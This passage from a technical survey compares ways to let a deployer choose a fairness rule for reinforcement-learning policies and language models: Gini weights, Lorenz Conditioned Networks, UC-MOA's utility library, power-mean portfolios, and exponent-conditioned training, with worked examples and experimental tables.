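With two people, this control has one setting, the weight on the worse-off person, which runs from 0.5 (the average) to 1 (maximin). On the earlier curved front, a perfect network would behave the same under this control as under the linear dial up to a weight of 0.90. Above 0.90, this control would keep the network at the equal outcome, while the linear dial overshoots and leaves person 2 worse off. Unlike a linear weight of 0.90, a Gini setting of 0.90 would also keep producing the maximin outcome after the front shrinks. Gini weights are therefore a much safer control than linear weights for a deployer who wants maximin.

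Gini weights don't help as much with Nash welfare. On the curved front, the deployer would still need to know that the right setting is 0.75. On the flat front, a Gini weight below 0.6 selects (1, 4) and one above 0.6 selects (2.2, 2.2), so no setting singles out the Nash optimum between them.

The experiments covered three tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. Siddique and colleagues report that their networks had higher Gini welfare than Envelope and two other methods on all three. The version with accrued rewards and random actions also had the largest hypervolume on each task, but its lead over Envelope on advertisements was tiny (10.62 versus 10.55, with a spread of about 2).

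The welfare comparison leaves open whether linear weights can do as well. Siddique and colleagues computed each method's scores over all the policies it had learned, so Envelope's results include settings that deliberately favour one objective. A deployer would instead compare Envelope's best setting. They also tested the wildlife networks with unseen weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and their networks gave more balanced populations than Envelope's. But Gini welfare sorts its weights from largest to smallest, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) describe the same rule.

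The theorems concern which policies are fair but don't show that the training updates find them. The method is also limited to tasks with a finite list of actions.

### Networks that take a target return

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024), Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues avoid choosing a welfare rule before training. They sort each return vector from lowest to highest and take running totals, so (1, 4) becomes (1, 5) and (2, 2) becomes (2, 4). One vector *Lorenz-dominates* another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The Lorenz front contains the vectors that no other vector Lorenz-dominates.

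This is a useful filter for a deployer who wants a power mean. If one vector Lorenz-dominates another, the first can be built from the second by giving people more and transferring returns to those who are worse off. Every power mean with a finite p below 1 rises under such changes, so its optimum is on the Lorenz front. On the flat front, the Lorenz front runs from (2.2, 2.2) to (1, 4), the same stretch that contains the power-mean optima.

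A parameter λ between 0 and 1 loosens the filter by comparing policies on λ times the sorted vector plus (1 − λ) times its running totals. At λ = 0 this gives the Lorenz front. At λ = 1 only the sorted vectors count, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because (2, 4) dominates (1, 3). Michailidis and colleagues prove that the set of remaining policies never shrinks as λ rises and always stays inside the Pareto front. The deployer still has to pick one policy from that set.

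The network, called a Lorenz Conditioned Network, takes a desired return vector as an input. It learns by imitating its own past episodes, each labelled with the returns that episode produced. The training procedure then sets the desired returns slightly above the best so far, uses the network to generate new episodes, and keeps those whose returns are closest to the Lorenz front.

An earlier workshop paper, *Lorenz Conditioned Networks for Fair Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with this filter the network may keep imitating episodes that leave someone with nothing. For example, the vectors (8, 0) and (3, 4) have running totals of (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates the other. One of the paper's remedies is to take the episode with the highest total, divide that total equally, and keep the episodes closest to the result, here (4, 4). This pushes the network towards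 equal returns, so it suits maximin better than Nash welfare.

In the main test, the network planned a new public transport line in Xi'an for up to ten groups of residents. The later paper adds Amsterdam and reports that the method outperformed common multi-objective methods, particularly with many groups.

A deployer can use such a network with any exponent by calculating M_p for each return vector the network has learned and requesting the one with the highest value. The network may not achieve the requested returns, so the deployer has to measure the result. Siddique and colleagues object that training on specific return targets limits how well a network generalizes. In their experiments, the method that Lorenz Conditioned Networks extend was among the worst on all three tasks, but they didn't test Lorenz Conditioned Networks themselves.

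### UC-MOA and its library of utility functions

*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) conditions a language model on a number that identifies a utility function. The developer first trains a library of these functions, each a small neural network that combines a response's rewards into one score. The networks' structure ensures that a higher reward never lowers the score. The training objective favors functions that differ in their scores and in how quickly those scores change, so that the library covers many kinds of preference.

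The language model then learns what the numbers mean:

1. Score every response in a dataset with every utility function.
2. For each function, rank the responses. Label each response with the function that ranks it highest relative to the others.
3. Add the label to the prompt and train the model to reproduce the response.
4. Let the model write new responses, label them in the same way, keep the good ones and train on those too.

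Cheng and colleagues use labels because language models handle numbers unreliably. This unreliability is a problem for methods such as Rewards-in-Context, which write target rewards into the prompt. At deployment, the user can describe their preferences as a vector, or score a few example responses so the system can find the function that best matches their scores.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as an assistant and as a summarizer of Reddit posts. With ten preferences and two rewards, training the assistant took 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context, 69.5 for rewarded soups and 726.5 for training a separate model for each preference. They report that the assistant's Pareto fronts lay outside those of all three other methods.

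In a user study, twelve people compared answers from UC-MOA and Rewards-in-Context to five prompts, and preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes. The significance test treats these votes as independent, but each prompt had only one pair of answers, so the evidence is weaker than 60 independent votes would be. The study also didn't test whether different labels satisfy people with different preferences, because the raters judged which answer was better at being both funny and helpful. Cheng and colleagues did check one label, the ninth utility function, and the responses they requested with it scored higher on that function than on any other.

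The library doesn't attach a welfare rule to each number, which is the main problem for a deployer who wants a particular rule. Its functions needn't be concave or treat people alike, so the function for a given number may favour one group. A developer could fill the library with power means instead, but two steps would then cause problems.

The labels record which function suits a response best, even if the response is poor. Suppose the library contains the average and the minimum, and the dataset contains responses that score (9, 1), (2, 9), (4, 4) and (3, 3). The last two both rank higher on the minimum than on the average, so the model learns to write them equally often when the user requests the minimum, although (4, 4) is better. Later rounds of training can correct this only if they discard the weaker responses.

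Preference vectors cause the other problem. The system converts the user's vector into target rewards and picks the utility function with the highest score at that target. The power mean never falls as p rises, so this step would always pick the average, which has the highest p of the candidates, or a function that ties with it. Using scored examples instead would avoid this.

UC-MOA's theorem states that no other policy gives a better distribution of rewards than the model's policies. But the theorem assumes that the model maximizes each utility function, which training doesn't guarantee. The functions also apply to single responses, so the method aims to maximize expected welfare rather than the welfare of expected rewards.

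### A short list of policies for every exponent

A deployer may not know which exponent p to use, or may have to satisfy people who disagree about it. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues show how to build a *portfolio*, a short list of policies. For every p up to 1, the list contains a policy whose welfare is at least a times the best possible, where a is a given approximation factor such as 0.9. The method works both for the welfare of expected returns and for expected welfare.

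It relies on the fact that the power mean of a fixed vector never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's welfare at exponent p is at least 90% of the best possible welfare at a higher exponent q. At any exponent between them, the policy's welfare is at least as high as at p, and the best possible welfare is no higher than at q. This one comparison therefore guarantees that the policy achieves at least 90% of the best possible welfare at every exponent from p to q.

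The list has to start somewhere above minus infinity. For N people, Kim and colleagues start at

p_0 = −ln N / ln(1/a).

For four people (N = 4) and a = 0.9, p_0 is −1.386/0.105, or about −13. At a negative exponent −k, the power mean is at most N^(1/k) times the minimum. At p_0 this factor is exactly 1/a, so the minimum is at least 90% of the power mean. The best policy for p_0 therefore achieves at least 90% of the optimum for maximin and for every exponent below p_0. Raising a to 0.99 lowers p_0 to about −138.

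From each exponent p, a line search finds the next one:

1. Find the best policy for p. Set a lower bound at p and an upper bound at 1.
2. If the policy's welfare at the lower bound is at least a times the best possible welfare at the upper bound, stop. The policy covers everything from p to the upper bound, which becomes the next exponent.
3. Otherwise, find the best possible welfare at the midpoint of the bounds. If the policy's welfare at the lower bound is at least √a times this, raise the lower bound to the midpoint. If not, reduce the upper bound to the midpoint. Then go back to step 2.

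The search could use a instead of √a in step 3, but the stricter √a test makes it finish sooner. The whole procedure ends when the next exponent is 1.

On the curved front, with a = 0.9, it starts at about −6.6 and produces five policies.

| Exponent | Returns | Covers exponents up to | Linear weight on person 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.58 | (0.92, 1.19) | −0.89 | 0.87 |
| −0.89 | (0.81, 1.74) | 0.05 | 0.81 |
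| 0.05 | (0.70, 2.15) | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.53 | (0.56, 2.49) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 0.76 | (0.45, 2.67) | 1 | 0.60 |

This takes seven optimizations, one for each exponent in the table and two more at −2.79 and 1. The last column shows that the developer could store the portfolio as five settings of a linear dial. Two policies that return (0.86, 1.53) and (0.60, 2.40) would be enough for the same guarantee, but the procedure doesn't minimize the number of policies.

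Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the length. Let κ be the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. With the possible exception of the last step, the best possible welfare rises by a factor of at least 1/√a from each exponent to the next, and it can't rise by more than a factor of κ overall. The number of policies is therefore at most about

1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/a).

For κ = 10 and a = 0.9, this is about 45. The limit doesn't depend on the number of people, whereas the number of weight settings in a grid grows very quickly as the number of people increases.

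The proof assumes that the developer can find the exact optimum for each exponent and that all rewards are positive. Another result shows that the best policy for p loses little welfare at a nearby exponent q, which justifies starting the training for q from that policy. The proven limit on this loss is very loose. With κ = 10 and exponents only 0.01 apart, the limit is 23% of the highest possible return.

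### How small the portfolios were in experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first is to divide aid among twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster. The second is to decide which of 2,100 women should get a personal call each week, using data from ARMMAN, an Indian organization that sends health messages to mothers. The third is a taxi task with four routes.

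The table shows the lowest welfare that each portfolio achieved at any exponent, as a share of the best available. "Solves" counts how many times the method had to find the best policy for some exponent. The last column gives the result for the same number of policies trained at random exponents.

| Task | Policies | Solves | Portfolio | Budget version | Random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
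| Disaster | 2 | 9 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| Disaster | 4 | 43 | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| Health | 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Health | 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 3 | 44 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 8 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Taxi | 10 | 144 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The budget version needs only one solve per policy. It starts with p_0 and 1, then repeatedly adds the midpoint of the interval that seems worst covered. It has no guarantee, but it usually performs almost as well, so it's the better choice when every solve means training a policy.

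The solves in these experiments took much less computation than that, because Kim and colleagues only had to compare the welfare of a finite set of existing policies for each exponent. The disaster task had 10,000 candidates, built from simple priorities such as helping the poorest first, and the health task had 200. The shares in the table are therefore measured against the best candidate, and a policy outside the set might do better. If the scheduler's only candidates were A and B, for example, a portfolio of both would score 1.000 at every exponent, although tossing a coin between them gives 6% more Nash welfare.

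The taxi results also fall outside the theorem, which requires positive rewards, because the taxi gets 0 for moving and −10 for an invalid pick-up or drop-off. The portfolio of eight policies reached 0.87 against a target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

A portfolio is useful even if nobody chooses an exponent. For the health task, Kim and colleagues plot how three policies affect women of different ages and levels of education. Staff can compare these outcomes directly, which is easier than deciding between p = −1 and p = −2.

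### A table from p to weights

A developer who already has a reliable weight-conditioned network can keep it unchanged and add a table that maps exponents to weights. For each exponent, the developer finds the supporting weights with one of the searches described earlier and stores them. The deployer sets the exponent p, and the system looks up the weights. The portfolio's line search is a good way to choose which exponents to include.

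This works well when each weight vector has one best policy, as on a curved front or with KL regularization. On a flat front, where many exponents share the same weights, the table must also store the mixing probabilities. With a penalty, the table may need a different β for each exponent.

If the front moves, the developer has to search again but doesn't have to retrain the network, as long as it still follows its weights.

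### Networks that take the exponent itself

The most direct control would be a network that takes p or α as an input. None of the language-model methods described so far does this, and it's unclear whether any published one does. Work on networking and resource allocation uses α as a parameter of the objective. For example, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts an algorithm for several cooperating agents to an α-fair objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) trains a scheduler for a cellular network with α set to 2. Its method did better than choosing users at random, but two standard algorithms that used fairness as their reward did not.

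A developer could train an exponent-conditioned language model by combining the weight searches with a conditioned network. For the welfare of groups' expected rewards, each round would look like this:

1. Draw an exponent p and add it to the prompt.
2. Generate responses, and update a running estimate of each group's average reward J_i at exponents near p.
3. Give each group a weight proportional to J_i^(p−1), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
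4. Train the model on the weighted reward, with a KL penalty to keep the policy from switching back and forth.

Each exponent needs its own averages in step 2, because the maximin policy and the Nash welfare policy give people different returns. If welfare applies to each response instead, the developer can skip steps 2 and 3 and use the power mean of the response's rewards.

How the developer draws p matters, because changing p has little effect on the policy over most of its range. On the curved front, about two-thirds of the change in the supporting weight happens above p = 0, but only 13% of the draws are above 0 if the developer draws p evenly between −6.6 and 1. Drawing 1/(2 − p) evenly instead raises that share to 57%. Using 1/(2 − p) also gives the network an input between 0 and 1, with maximin at 0 and the average at 1.

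The rewards have to be positive, but reward models often produce negative scores. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) allows returns of zero except when α = 1, but a zero return still causes division by zero when α is above 1. The developer can subtract a fixed baseline that lies below every score, instead of replacing negative scores with zero as Xiong and Singh did. They should use the same baseline for every exponent, because the baseline affects how policies rank.

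Very negative exponents make the updates unstable. At p = −13, the slope of the α-fair sum (apart from constant factors) is u^(−14), which is 10^14 for a return of 0.1. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 solves this, and working with logarithms avoids numerical overflow. But the weights are still sensitive to noise. If two groups' returns are 2.0 and 2.1, the worse-off group gets about two-thirds of the weight at p = −13 and over 99% at p = −100. At p = −100, a measurement error that reversed their order would therefore move nearly all the weight to the other group. The starting exponent from the portfolio method is a sensible place to stop, because going lower can improve the minimum by only a small, known percentage.

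Even then, the network might not have learned the best policy for each p. The developer could test this by measuring the returns at many exponents and checking that the policy for each p has a higher M_p than the policies for the other exponents.

### Choosing a control

A deployer who has settled on one welfare rule doesn't need any of these controls, and training directly for that rule is simpler. Gini weights, or Tchebycheff scalarization with the same z_i for everyone, suit a deployer who mainly wants to protect the worst-off person. A portfolio is the best starting point for a deployer who wants to choose among power means. It works without convexity, lets people judge actual outcomes, and is the only one of the four options below with a guarantee for every exponent p. Exponent conditioning is worth the extra training only if p has to change often and in small steps.

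| Control | What the deployer sets | Guarantee | What to redo when the front moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | One weight per person | On a convex set, some weights reach any Pareto optimal policy, though others may tie with it | Find new weights |
| Table from p to weights | An exponent from a list | The same as for linear weights, at the listed exponents | Search for every entry again |
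| Portfolio | One policy from a short list | At least a times the best welfare for every p up to 1, if rewards are positive and each solve is exact | Measure the candidates again and rebuild the list, training new policies if needed |
| Exponent conditioning | Any exponent in the trained range | None | Continue training with new estimates of the returns |
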